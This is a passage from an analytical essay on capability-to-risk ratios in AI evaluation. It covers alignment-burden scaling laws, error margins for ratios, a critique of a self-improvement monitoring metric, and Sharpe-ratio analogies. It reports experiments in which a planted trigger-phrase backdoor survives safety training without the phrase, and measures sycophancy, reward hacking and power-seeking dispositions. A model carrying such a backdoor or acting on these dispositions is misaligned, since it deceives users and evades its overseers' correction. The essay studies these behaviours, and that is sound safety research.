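If the incident rate grows with capability C as C^β and the harm per incident as C^s, expected harm per use grows as C^(β+s), so the elasticities add. With β = −0.5 and s = 1, doubling capability cuts the incident rate by 29% but raises expected harm per use by 41%. If people also use more capable models more often, the exponent for total harm also includes the elasticity of use.

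A smooth exponent may be the wrong way to describe how risk grows with capability. Fogelson and colleagues note that, for some dangers, most of the harm may arrive once a model crosses a threshold, such as reliably helping someone to reproduce a software vulnerability. Below the threshold, capability could double with almost no effect on harm, and an elasticity measured there would not predict the jump.

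### Alignment burden as a share of the budget

The severity of future incidents is very hard to estimate, but an evaluator can leave it out by asking how much work it takes to keep a risk below a fixed limit as models grow. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, calls this work the alignment burden. It is the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a safety target, such as an unsafe rate of at most 10%. For each risk, Canale proposes the power law

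B = aN^α,

where B is the burden and N is a measure of capability. The burden could be the number of distinct failures that a fixed search finds, the training data or computing power needed to reach the target, or the capability lost on the way there.

If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, the burden's share of the budget grows as N^(α−1). Canale distinguishes three "worlds". If α is below 1, the share shrinks and "scaling helps". If α is about 1, the share stays roughly constant and alignment keeps pace. If α is above 1, the share grows without limit and the developer accumulates "alignment debt". Canale assigns a risk to a world only if the whole error interval for α lies below 0.9, between 0.9 and 1.1, or above 1.1, and otherwise calls the risk undetermined.

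B/N is a share only if burden and budget are amounts of the same resource, such as computing power. If the burden is counted in training examples and the budget in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), B/N isn't a share, and an exponent of 1 has no special meaning. In Canale's second study, the computing power needed to process one example is proportional to the model's size, so the exponent is 1 higher when the burden is measured in computing power than in examples. An exponent of −0.52 in examples is therefore the same result as 0.48 in computing power, and the break-even exponent is 0 in examples and 1 in computing power.

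The threshold also depends on how fast the budget grows. Canale points out that if the budget grows as N^β, a burden outgrows it only when the burden's exponent exceeds β. Developers who want the most from their computing power increase parameters and training text in equal proportion, so doubling the parameters quadruples the computation needed for training, and the threshold is 2. A burden with an exponent of 1.5 would then outgrow the model's size but take up a shrinking share of the training budget. Canale also allows N to be a capability score, but if the score's zero is arbitrary, the exponent would be as unstable as the 4.3 in the table above.

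Exponents for different risks can't be averaged either. In a toy model, Canale assumes that each correction permanently uses up some of a model's capacity. In the "balance" version, the basic exponent is 1, but the burden of correcting reward hacking (gaming the measure used in training) grows with an exponent of 1.15. As the model doubles in size each round, its free capacity first rises from 53% to 61%. Then the burden of correcting reward hacking outgrows the model's capacity, and by round 22 there isn't enough left for the corrections. The numbers are invented, but in any sum of power laws, the term with the largest exponent eventually dominates.

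### What Canale measured

For the first measurement, Canale reanalysed public data on Pythia, a family of small language models. Other researchers had trained the models as text classifiers, then repeatedly attacked each one with an automated method and trained it on the results. Canale registered the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes and calculated how much computing power this defence needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10%. For a spam filter in eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the exponent was 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78).

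All the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so their original training compute was proportional to their size and the threshold was 1. The largest model took about 340 times as much compute to train as the smallest, and about 33 times as much to defend. The compute used for defence therefore fell from roughly 0.3% of training compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

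Part of that fall may come from the procedure. The smallest model went through 60 rounds of attack and training and the largest through 5, which probably inflated the figures for the small models. Among the four smallest sizes, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, but with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. The exponent also depends as much on the method as on the risk. When the researchers trained the models on a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target, so they could not estimate an exponent.

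Canale trained the models directly in the second study, which was also preregistered. The study covers seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four risks. Sycophancy means agreeing with a view the user has stated, truthfulness concerns false answers to factual questions, and dispositions are answers that favour things like power or self-preservation. The fourth risk is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Canale planted one in the five smallest models, up to 14 billion parameters, and then tried to train it away.

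| Risk | Exponent (computing power) | Interval used for the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, phrase known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, phrase unknown | None | None | Undetermined |

Scaling helps only in the sense that the computing power needed to correct a model's dispositions grows more slowly than the model's size. With an exponent of 0.48, the largest model takes about 11 times as much computing power to correct as the smallest, and it is 144 times as large.

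Sycophancy shows that the burden and the rate can scale very differently, and that neither result can be worked out from the other. Before any correction, the share of answers that matched the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. That is an elasticity of 0.09, or 0.29 when measured from Canale's reference level of 50%. The burden's exponent was 0.89, falling to 0.83 when Canale added two more runs at the largest size, because the single original run there had been unusually slow.

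The truthfulness result depends heavily on the models' starting rates of false answers. The smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest was almost at the 10% target before training began. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (measured in a comparable way) to 0.57, and the verdict became undetermined. The results for dispositions were much more robust, since their starting rates hardly varied with model size.

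For both truthfulness and dispositions, the slope gets steeper as models get larger. Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponents are 0.63 for truthfulness and 0.59 for dispositions. At 72 billion, the estimated local slopes are 1.15 and 0.99, with very wide intervals. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the small models, and at the largest sizes the burden may be growing as fast as model size.

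A mixture of easy and hard problems would produce this bend, which goes the opposite way from the one in mammal brains. For example, a burden of N^0.5 + 0.01N^1.5 has a slope on logarithmic axes of 0.51 at N = 1, 1.0 at N = 100 and 1.49 at N = 10,000. An evaluator who had tested only models below N = 100 would conclude that scaling helps, and would be badly wrong about the largest models.

Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition tests on five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and got exponents of −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions. Both conclusions stayed the same, but the one for dispositions depends on the smallest model, which lost too much general ability during training to meet the target. Without that model, the exponent for dispositions is 0.85 and the interval extends above 1.

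The backdoor is the most worrying case. When the training included the secret phrase, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. Without the phrase, it survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. Canale could not fit an exponent to the results without the phrase, because most of the models would need more examples than the study used, and how many more is unknown.

Canale draws no conclusion about today's most advanced models, which are larger than those in the study and often built differently. The burden also leaves out the work of finding the failures and checking that the correction worked. For models with 3 billion or more parameters, evaluation took 45% to 71% of the processor time. If this work grows faster than the training does, the share of the budget needed for safety could rise even where the measured exponent is below 1.

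## Putting an error margin on a ratio

Canale could leave several verdicts undetermined because each exponent had an error interval. Evaluators rarely quantify the uncertainty of even a single benchmark score, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025). A ratio needs an error margin more than a single score does, because errors in both scores affect it and division can magnify the error in the denominator.

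### How the errors in two scores combine

The items in a benchmark are a sample of the items its makers could have written, so a model's score depends partly on luck. The standard error is the typical size of that luck. For a score p that is the share of n items passed, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For example, a model with a safety score S of 0.80 on 200 items and a GPQA accuracy C of 0.60 on 198 questions has standard errors of 0.028 for S and 0.035 for C.

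The delta method estimates the error in a ratio by treating the ratio as a straight line near the measured scores. If luck changes S by a small fraction s and C by a small fraction c, S/C changes by a factor of about 1 + s − c, the same approximation that Pearson used. The two scores come from different items, so their errors are independent and the squares add:

standard error of S/C ≈ (S/C) × √((0.028/0.80)² + (0.035/0.60)²) ≈ 0.091.

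A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the ratio is 1.33 ± 0.18. About three quarters of the variance comes from C, so adding GPQA questions would narrow the interval more than adding safety items. If both scores came from the same answers, their errors would be correlated and the formula would need an extra term, which Franz includes.

The AgentHarm scores of the 18 models come from only 44 tasks each. Tasks can earn partial credit, so the formula gives an upper limit on the standard error. Assuming 198 GPQA questions, S/C is at most this uncertain: 1.00 ± 0.18 for o3-mini and 1.25 ± 0.58 for Mistral-Nemo. Mistral-Nemo's higher ratio could easily be due to chance. But the safety scores before division clearly favor o3-mini, at 0.77 to 0.35, a gap of more than four standard errors.

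These margins assume independent items. If all four versions of each AgentHarm task had the same result, the true standard error for the full set of 440 would be twice what the formula gives. The 1.96 rule also assumes that a score's errors follow a bell curve, which may be wrong for small tests. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time when based on 100 questions. The margins also leave out the effect of changing the scorer, which can move a safety score much more than chance does.

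### Two unsafe answers in 200

C/R is much less stable than S/C when a model is very safe. If a model gives 2 unsafe answers in 200 and has a GPQA accuracy of 0.60, R is 0.01 and C/R is 60. One more unsafe answer would lower C/R to 40, and one fewer would raise it to 120, so a single mistake by an automated judge would change the ratio greatly.

The usual formula gives a 95% interval for R from −0.4% to 2.4%, although a rate can't be negative. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which collects all the true rates that could plausibly have produced the result. With z = 1.96, its limits are

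(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 2 in 200, the interval for R is 0.27% to 3.57%. Dividing 0.60 by these limits gives a C/R between 17 and 218, a 13-fold range, before counting the error in C. The more conservative Clopper-Pearson interval has almost the same upper limit for R but a lower limit of 0.12%, which raises the upper limit of C/R to nearly 500. By contrast, S/C for this model is 1.65 ± 0.19.

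If the model gives no unsafe answers, C/R is undefined. The Wilson interval for R is then 0 to 1.9%, so an evaluator can report that C/R is at least about 32 but can't give an upper limit.

Franz's simulations suggest that the delta method is safe for 95% intervals if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its value. When the denominator is a low unsafe rate, its standard error is about 1/√k of its value, where k is the number of unsafe answers. The rule therefore requires about nine unsafe answers, or about 900 test items for a model with a true unsafe rate of 1%. With only two unsafe answers, the delta method gives a ratio of 60 ± 83, a range that includes impossible negative values.

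### Fieller's interval

The statistician E. C. Fieller published a more reliable method in 1940, in a paper on standardising insulin. To find the plausible values of a ratio y/x, the evaluator tries each candidate value ρ and calculates y − ρx. If ρ is the true ratio, the result should be zero apart from luck. For independent errors, Fieller's interval keeps every ρ that satisfies

|y − ρx| ≤ 1.96 × √(SE_y² + ρ² × SE_x²),

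where SE_y and SE_x are the standard errors. For the first example, with S = 0.80 and C = 0.60, the interval is 1.17 to 1.53, almost the same as the delta method's 1.16 to 1.51.

The two methods differ when the denominator might be zero. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) explains this with a graph of y against x, on which a ratio is the slope of a line from the origin. An ellipse around the measured point shows its uncertainty, and Fieller's limits are the slopes of the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where x is zero, some lines from the origin through the ellipse are almost vertical, so the slopes have no limit. If the ellipse contains the origin, every line from the origin passes through it, so the data rule out no ratio.

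Change ratios are prone to this problem because the denominator is often a small difference between two scores. Suppose an evaluator divides the safety a new version lost by the capability it gained (the inverse of the change ratio defined earlier). Safety fell by 5 points, with a standard error of 2 points. The table shows three possible capability gains, each with a standard error of 1.5 points.

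| Capability gain | Safety lost per point gained | Delta method, 95% | Fieller's method, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 0.83 | 0.06 to 1.60 | 0.17 to 2.02 |
| 3 points | 1.67 | −0.4 to 3.8 | 0.32 to 84 |
| 1 point | 5.00 | −10 to 20 | Below −1.95 or above 0.65 |

When the measured gain is 1 point, its 95% interval runs from −1.9 to +3.9 points. If the true gain is tiny, the model lost a lot of safety for each point gained. If capability fell, the ratio is negative. Fieller's method therefore rules out only ratios between −1.95 and 0.65. If safety had fallen by only 2 points, with the same standard error, the method would not rule out any ratio.

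Any method that always gives a ratio finite limits can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence, according to a proof by Gleser and Hwang (1987) that Franz cites. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) shows that valid finite intervals are possible up to a certain confidence level, but only if a known bound keeps the denominator away from zero. Reporting only the ratios with finite intervals doesn't solve the problem, because the true confidence for that group can be arbitrarily low.

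A standard error of 1.5 points is already small for a gain in capability. If two versions each score about 60% on separate sets of 198 questions, the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points, and reducing it to 1.5 would take about 2,100 questions per version. Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number needed, because differences in question difficulty largely cancel out. If only a tenth of 198 shared questions were answered correctly by one version and incorrectly by the other, the standard error would be about 2.2 points.

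### The mean of ratios and the ratio of means

An evaluator with results for many tasks can calculate a ratio for each task and average the ratios, or divide the average numerator by the average denominator. The two methods can give very different values. Suppose a model's quality improves by 0.10 on each of two tasks, while its behaviour drifts by 0.50 on the first and 0.10 on the second. The two ratios are 0.2 and 1.0, so the mean of ratios is 0.60. The ratio of means is 0.10/0.30 = 0.33.

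The mean of ratios counts both tasks equally, while the ratio of means gives more weight to the task with more drift. Either can be legitimate. The ratio of means measures how much the model improved relative to its total drift.

Random error in the denominators also pushes the mean of ratios upwards. If a true denominator of 10 is measured once as 5 and once as 15, the average of 1/5 and 1/15 is 0.133 instead of 0.1. *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* (Ogliore, Huss and Nagashima, 2011) found this bias in isotope measurements, where an instrument counts two kinds of atoms over many cycles. By the paper's formulas, if the true ratio is 1 and the instrument counts about 10 atoms of each kind per cycle, the mean of ratios is about 1.12 on average, however many cycles there are. Adding up the counts from 100 cycles before dividing gives about 1.001.

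More data can make the error margin less reliable, because the margin shrinks around the wrong value. In Franz's simulations, intervals based on the mean of ratios were often accurate with 20 pairs of measurements but inaccurate with 500.

An identity that Hartley and Ross published in 1954, and that *Design-Based Ratio Estimators and Central Limit Theorems for Clustered, Blocked RCTs* (2020) applies to randomised trials, connects the two averages:

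mean of ratios = (mean numerator − covariance of ratios and denominators) / mean denominator.

The covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so a paper's means and standard deviations are enough to calculate the largest possible gap between the mean of ratios and the ratio of means.

### SAHOO's Capability Alignment Ratio

This check is useful for the Capability Alignment Ratio that Sahoo and colleagues proposed in March 2026. They tested SAHOO, their framework for monitoring self-improvement, with the small open model Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, 63 each in code, truthfulness and school mathematics. In each cycle, the model answers a task, and the framework scores the answer for quality, checks it against a list of constraints and measures its drift. The feedback goes into the next cycle's prompt. A run lasts up to 20 cycles but stops early if, for example, quality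 levels off or drift passes a threshold of about 0.44.

At cycle c, the ratio is

CAR_c = (Q_c − Q_0) / GDI_c,

where Q is quality and GDI, the Goal Drift Index, is the cumulative drift from the starting model. The index is a weighted average of four kinds of change: meaning (38%), the distribution of outputs (29%), structure (21%) and vocabulary (12%).

The table compares the ratios that Sahoo and colleagues report with ratios calculated from their mean gains and drifts. The fifth column gives the highest possible mean of ratios, calculated with the Hartley-Ross identity from the standard deviations they report. This calculation assumes that the gains, drifts and ratios all refer to the same tasks at the same cycle.

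| Domain | Mean gain | Mean drift | Ratio of means | Highest possible mean of ratios | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.123 | 0.320 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Truthfulness | 0.026 | 0.354 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | 0.116 | 0.330 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

Averaging the ratios task by task could raise them by only about 0.05, so it can't explain the reported values. Sampling error is also too small to explain them. Even with the least favourable correlation between gain and drift, the delta method gives a margin of about 0.10 for code and mathematics and 0.03 for truthfulness.

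Averaging over different cycles could make a larger difference, because a cycle with very little drift can have a very high ratio. But Sahoo and colleagues write that the ratio starts close to 1, falls to roughly 0.6 to 0.7 by the second or third cycle and then stabilises. At a drift of 0.35, a ratio of 0.6 requires a quality gain of 0.21, but the mean gains by the end were only about 0.12 for code and mathematics and 0.03 for truthfulness. Sahoo and colleagues don't state how they averaged the ratios, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

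The reported ratios and the ratio of means both support the paper's finding that truthfulness was harder to improve than code, but how much harder depends on which is used. The model gained 11% less quality per unit of drift on truthfulness than on code by the reported ratios, and 81% less by the ratio of means.

Drift measures only distance from the starting model, so even a correctly averaged ratio would not measure capability gained per unit of harm. The structural part of the index includes features such as an answer's length, and doubling the length gives that feature its maximum drift, even if the longer answer is better. A model that stops giving a dangerous answer also drifts. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the starting model is misaligned, the index measures distance from that misaligned behaviour. Inserting one "not" into a safety instruction could be disastrous but cause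 very little drift.

The constraint checks come closer to measuring harm, but the ratio doesn't include them. All 170 violations occurred on the truthfulness tasks, and 91 of them were fabrications. A fabricated answer that stayed close to the original in wording and structure would barely lower the ratio.

### The incremental ratio and its small constant

Sahoo and colleagues also define a ratio for each cycle's change:

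(Q_c − Q_{c−1}) / (GDI_c − GDI_{c−1}).

One rule for using the ratio of change in quality to change in drift is to continue when it is large, and to stop or return to an earlier version when it is small or negative. But the model can move back towards its starting behaviour, which makes the denominator negative. If quality rises by 0.02 while drift falls by 0.01, both changes are welcome, but the ratio is −2, which under the rule is a reason to stop. If quality falls by 0.02 and drift falls by 0.01, the ratio is +2, which looks like a reason to continue.

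The denominator, the change in drift between successive cycles, will also often be close to zero, because drift levelled off on average by the third to fifth cycle. The 95% margin for a task's drift was about ±0.042, so the margin for the change is about ±0.06 if the errors in successive cycles are independent. Most later changes are probably too small to distinguish from zero, in which case Fieller's interval for the ratio would be unbounded.

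Sahoo and colleagues recommend smoothing both changes over several cycles, which reduces the noise, but the denominator can still be close to zero once drift has levelled off. They also recommend adding a small constant, ε, to the denominator. The table shows the ratio for a quality gain of 0.01 with three choices of ε.

| Change in drift | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
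| +0.001 | 9.1 | 5.0 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| −0.001 | −11 | Undefined | 1.1 |

When drift changes by 0.05, the constant ε barely affects the ratio. When drift doesn't change, the ratio is the quality gain divided by ε, so the choice of ε determines its size. In the last row, ε also determines the ratio's sign, and setting ε to 0.001 causes the division by zero that the constant was meant to prevent.

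Sahoo and colleagues also describe the constant ε as a lower bound on the denominator. If the program replaces any change below ε with ε, it avoids zero and negative denominators. But a cycle that reduces drift by 0.05 then gets the same denominator as one that leaves drift unchanged.

A lower bound is harmless when the denominator is almost always far above it. *Differentially private ratio statistics* (2025) divides counts after adding random noise to protect privacy, and keeps the noisy denominator at 1 or more. With a true count of 10 and one common level of noise, the chance that the noisy count falls below 1 is less than 1 in 10,000. In SAHOO, near-zero changes in drift are normal after the first few cycles, so the bound would often determine the result.

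A stopping rule can avoid dividing by the change in drift. If a developer requires a quality gain of at least 0.5 per unit of drift, the program can check whether the quality gain minus 0.5 times the change in drift is positive. This is the quantity y − ρx from Fieller's method, so its error margin is easy to calculate, and it remains defined when drift doesn't change. It also gives sensible results in the two cases where the incremental ratio fails. If quality rises by 0.02 and drift falls by 0.01, the result is +0.025 and the model continues. If quality falls by 0.02 and drift falls by 0.01, the result is −0.015 and the model stops.

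## Why dividing return by risk works in finance, and when it would for AI models

Even a precisely measured ratio is useful for a decision only if a higher value means a better choice. For the Sharpe ratio, this follows from simple algebra if investors can do certain things with their money. The same argument supports a ratio of capability to risk only if people can do the equivalent things with an AI model.

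### The Sharpe ratio of one fund

The economist William Sharpe introduced his measure in *Mutual Fund Performance* (1966), calling it the "reward-to-variability ratio". He wanted to compare investment funds without favouring those that had earned high returns merely by taking large risks. The measure divides a fund's average excess return, meaning its return above that of a riskless asset, by the standard deviation of that excess return. Sharpe's 1994 paper *The Sharpe Ratio* allows other benchmarks in place of the riskless asset, such as a stock index.

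In *Risk-Adjusted Performance of Mutual Funds*, Simons (1998) calculates the ratio for an invented stock fund, with a money market fund of US Treasury bills as the riskless asset. Over twelve months, the stock fund's return exceeds the riskless return by an average of 1.60 percentage points a month, with a standard deviation of 3.28 points, so its monthly ratio is 0.49. To get an annual ratio, Simons multiplies the average by 12 and the standard deviation by √12, which gives 19.25/11.36 = 1.69. Two funds' ratios are therefore comparable only if both are monthly or both are annual.

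### Why the highest ratio is best

Sharpe's online text *Portfolios of Two Assets* has an example in which a riskless asset pays 6% and a fund has an expected return of 10% with a standard deviation of 15%. If an investor puts a share x of their money in the fund and the rest in the riskless asset, they get

expected return = 6% + 4% × x and standard deviation = 15% × x.

A share of 1.5 means that the investor borrows half as much again at 6% and puts all of it in the fund.

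| Share in the fund | Expected return | Standard deviation | Total return / standard deviation | Excess return / standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 7.5% | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 15% | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 12% | 22.5% | 0.53 | 0.27 |

On a graph of expected return against standard deviation, all these choices lie on a straight line whose slope is the Sharpe ratio. The ratio is the same for all of them because x cancels out. The table also shows why Sharpe subtracted the riskless return. If he had divided the total return instead, investors could have raised the ratio just by moving money out of the fund.

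Every fund has a line like this, starting from the same riskless point, so the fund with the steepest line offers the highest return at any level of risk. In an example from Simons, Fund X has an expected excess return of 12% and a standard deviation of 9%, a ratio of 1.33. Fund Y has an expected excess return of 6% and a standard deviation of 4%, a ratio of 1.5. An investor with $1,000 who wants an excess return of 12% can borrow another $1,000 and put $2,000 in Fund Y. That gives an expected 12% with a standard deviation of 8%, compared with 9% for Fund X.

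A cautious investor should also choose Fund Y. To get a standard deviation of 4% from Fund X, they would put 44% of their money in it and earn an excess return of 5.3%, compared with 6% from Fund Y. An investor's appetite for risk therefore affects how much they lend or borrow, but not which fund they choose. Sharpe's Nobel lecture, *Capital Asset Prices with and without Negative Holdings* (1990), extends this to a whole market. If investors agree about the prospects of every asset and can borrow and lend freely at the riskless rate, they all hold the same mix of risky assets, in different amounts.

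### Choosing a fund without borrowing

Investors who can't borrow may have good reason to choose the fund with the lower ratio. Only Fund X can give them an excess return of 12%, because Fund Y can't give more than 6% without borrowing. They then need a measure that includes their own attitude to risk. In *Mutual Fund Performance Measures, Factor Models, and Fund Style and Selection*, a set of lecture slides, Sharpe contrasts ratios with measures of the form

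average return − k × risk,

where k is how much return the investor would give up to avoid one unit of risk. Fund X scores 12 − 9k and Fund Y scores 6 − 4k, so investors with k below 1.2 should choose Fund X and those with k above 1.2 should choose Fund Y.

Expensive borrowing has a milder effect. If the investor in Sharpe's 10% fund has to borrow at 8% instead of 6%, investing 1.5 times their own money returns 11% instead of 12%. The slope of the line falls from 0.27 to 0.13 where borrowing begins.

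*Mutual Fund Selection When Borrowing Is Restricted* (Levy, 2026) compares ways of ranking funds. With unrestricted borrowing, the Sharpe ratio agrees almost perfectly with investors' welfare, but under realistic borrowing limits the agreement "breaks down dramatically". Levy recommends ranking funds by the geometric mean of their returns, which is the steady rate of growth that would have produced the same final sum.

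An investor who can't borrow can still use the Sharpe ratio to make some choices. If the fund with the higher ratio also has the higher excess return, the investor can match the other fund's return at lower risk by putting only part of their money in the higher-ratio fund and the rest in a risk-free asset.

### The assumptions applied to AI models

The case for the Sharpe ratio assumes that return and risk are in the same units, a riskless asset exists, investors can scale a holding up or down, and the mean and standard deviation describe the returns well enough. Few of these conditions hold for ratios of benchmark scores.

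A fund's return and its standard deviation are both percentages of the same money. GPQA accuracy and AgentHarm scores come from unrelated tests, and neither measures the amount of benefit or harm. Ten more points on GPQA may help a chemistry lab a lot and a travel agency not at all.

The closest equivalent to a riskless asset is not using a model. People would still do some of the work themselves, so a model's return should include only the benefit beyond what they would have achieved. Not using a model also carries some risk, since people make mistakes. If a model causes less harm than the people it replaces and gets more done, there is no tradeoff and no need for a ratio.

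Scaling works in only one direction. On GPQA, random guessing can stand in for the riskless asset, since it earns 25% without any model. Suppose an operator sends a random share x of all requests to o3-mini, guesses the answers to the other science questions and ignores the other harmful requests. The expected scores are

C = 0.25 + 0.522x and R = 0.23x.

At x = 0.48, R is 0.11, the same as for Llama-3.1-8B, but accuracy is 50%, compared with 30.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Scaling down therefore makes sense, at least for average scores.

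Models cannot be scaled up the way investments can. Accuracy above guessing divided by R is 0.49 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.25 for Mistral-Large. By the logic of finance, 3.5 units of the Llama model would match Mistral-Large's accuracy of 44.0% with an R of 0.39 instead of 0.76. But nobody can hold 3.5 units of a model, and blending a model with "no model" cannot make it more capable. More computing time can raise a model's score, but we have no reason to expect its risk to rise in the same proportion.

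The standard deviation is a reasonable measure of risk for stock funds, even though investors mind losses much more than unexpected gains. Stock returns are roughly symmetrical, so funds that vary more also fall further. Simons cites a study in which Sharpe compared the standard deviation with the average monthly shortfall against Treasury bills in 1,286 stock funds and found a correlation of 0.93.

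The R in C/R is the average rate of bad behaviour, not a standard deviation, so C/R is more like a benefit-cost ratio than a Sharpe ratio. The difference matters when combining funds or models. If two funds have uncorrelated returns, each with a standard deviation of 15%, splitting money equally between them lowers the portfolio's standard deviation to 10.6%, because good months in one partly offset bad months in the other. But splitting work between two models that each behave unsafely in 10% of cases leaves the rate at 10%.

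### Ranking two models under a harm budget

A ratio has a much better justification when it compares measured benefit with measured harm, and both grow in proportion to use. People can then scale a model up or down by using it more or less. Let b be the average benefit of one use and h the average harm. If the total harm must not exceed a budget H, the model can have at most H/h uses, and the total benefit is

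H × b/h.

Since H is the same for every model, the one with the highest b/h gives the most benefit. Benefit and harm don't need to be in the same units, because the budget sets how much harm is acceptable.

Suppose an insurer wants a model to help its staff handle claims, and decides to accept at most $10,000 a year in customer losses from wrong decisions the model causes.

| | Model A | Model B |
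|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved per claim | 0.10 hours | 0.25 hours |
| Average loss to customers per claim | $0.02 | $0.10 |
| Hours saved per dollar lost | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Claims allowed by the budget | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Total hours saved | 50,000 | 25,000 |

Model B saves more time on each claim, but model A saves twice as much in total because the insurer can use it five times as often. The last row of the table resembles a finance measure by Modigliani and Modigliani (1997), which Simons describes. It multiplies a fund's Sharpe ratio by the standard deviation of a market index to give the excess return investors would have earned by scaling the fund to the market's risk. Hours saved at a fixed level of harm may likewise be easier to understand than hours per dollar.

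The same reasoning applies to dividing a budget among different tasks. Computer scientists call this the *fractional knapsack problem*. The best way to fill a bag of fixed volume with valuable materials is to take as much as possible of whatever is worth most per unit of volume, then of the next, until the bag is full. An insurer could likewise start with the task that saves the most hours per dollar of harm, then move to the next. This works only if tasks can be done in part. If one all-or-nothing project saves 6,000 hours for $1,000 of harm and another saves 40,000 hours for $10,000, the first has the better ratio, but choosing it leaves too little of the budget for the second, which saves more time.

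The ranking by b/h also requires enough work to use up the budget, which the insurer may not have.

| Claims per year | Best use of the two models | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 or more | A for 500,000 | 50,000 |
| 200,000 | A for 125,000, B for 75,000 | 31,250 |
| 100,000 | B for all | 25,000 |

With 200,000 claims, model A alone would save 20,000 hours and use only $4,000 of the budget. The insurer should use the remaining $6,000 to move some claims to model B. Each claim it moves saves an extra 0.15 hours and adds $0.08 of harm. With 100,000 claims, it should use only model B, even though model A's ratio is twice as high. The shortage of claims has the same effect as a ban on borrowing, because the insurer can't scale up model A.

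Replacing b/h with C/R requires more assumptions. The benefit of each use would have to be proportional to C, and the harm proportional to R, with the same factors for every model. In the 18-model table, o3-mini has a C/R of 3.36 and Llama-3.1-8B has 2.76. If o3-mini's harmful actions did 25% more damage on average, perhaps because it carries them out more competently, adjusting for that would lower its ratio to 2.69, below Llama-3.1-8B's. An evaluator would do better to estimate b and h from records of actual use.

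### Where the harm-budget ranking fails

Some harm doesn't depend on how much people use a model. Suppose the insurer has to connect model A to its customer database, and expects the resulting data leaks to cost $6,000 a year, however few claims the model handles. That leaves $4,000 for losses from wrong decisions, so model A can handle 200,000 claims and save 20,000 hours. Model B now saves more time (25,000 hours), although model A's b/h is still twice model B's.

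Harm can also grow faster than use. A few fake reviews on a shopping site do little damage, but many can make all its reviews worthless. If benefit grows in proportion to use and harm grows with the square of use, halving the use of a model doubles its benefit per unit of harm. The ratio then depends partly on how much people use the model, so comparing a popular model with an obscure one would be misleading.

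Limiting use may not reduce harm in proportion to benefit either. A cap on each customer's requests takes a lot of benefit away from honest heavy users, while a criminal may need only one answer. A developer that lets anyone download a model can't limit its use.

A single catastrophic event is even harder to fit into a budget. A one-in-a-million chance each year of losing $10 billion has an expected cost of $10,000 a year, which is the insurer's limit. Under the budget, this risk would count the same as 10,000 mistakes of $1 each. The insurer can compensate customers for those mistakes, but a $10 billion loss could bankrupt it. Testing is also unlikely to reveal such a risk. An evaluator would need about three million independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that failures happen in fewer than one in a million uses.

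If the catastrophe can happen only once, its expected harm doesn't grow in proportion to use. With a one-in-a-million chance per use, the probability that it has happened is 63% after a million uses and almost 100% after ten million. Ten times as much use brings ten times the benefit for less than twice the expected harm, so the ratio of benefit to expected harm is highest when the catastrophe is practically certain.

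The ranking also fails when only the more capable model can do the task. If model B can detect a rare kind of fraud and model A can't, using model A on more claims won't detect any of it, so model A's higher overall ratio is no reason to choose it for that task. The insurer has to decide whether detecting the fraud is worth the harm that model B would cause.

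## Failures of risk-adjusted ratios in finance and their counterparts in AI evaluation

The Sharpe ratio is meaningful because investors can scale their holdings in a fund up or down by borrowing and lending. But a fund with a higher ratio can still be plainly worse. Economists have traced this to negative returns, unusually large gains, manipulation, and short records that miss rare losses. All four problems also occur in AI evaluation, sometimes in benchmarks that use the Sharpe ratio itself.

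### Negative returns

Suppose Fund A and Fund B each return 2% less than the riskless rate. Fund A has a standard deviation of 10% and Fund B of 20%, so their Sharpe ratios are −0.2 and −0.1. Fund B scores better, although it is twice as volatile for the same return, because dividing a negative excess return by a larger standard deviation brings the ratio closer to zero.

Israelsen (2005), in *A refinement to the Sharpe ratio and information ratio*, proposed a correction. As CFA Institute's *Refining the Sharpe Ratio* (2010) explains, it adds an exponent to the standard deviation:

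corrected ratio = ER / SD^(ER/|ER|),

where ER is the excess return and SD its standard deviation. If the excess return is positive, the exponent is 1 and nothing changes. If it is negative, the exponent is −1, so the formula multiplies by the standard deviation instead of dividing. Fund A gets −0.02 × 0.10 = −0.002 and Fund B gets −0.004, which puts Fund A ahead.

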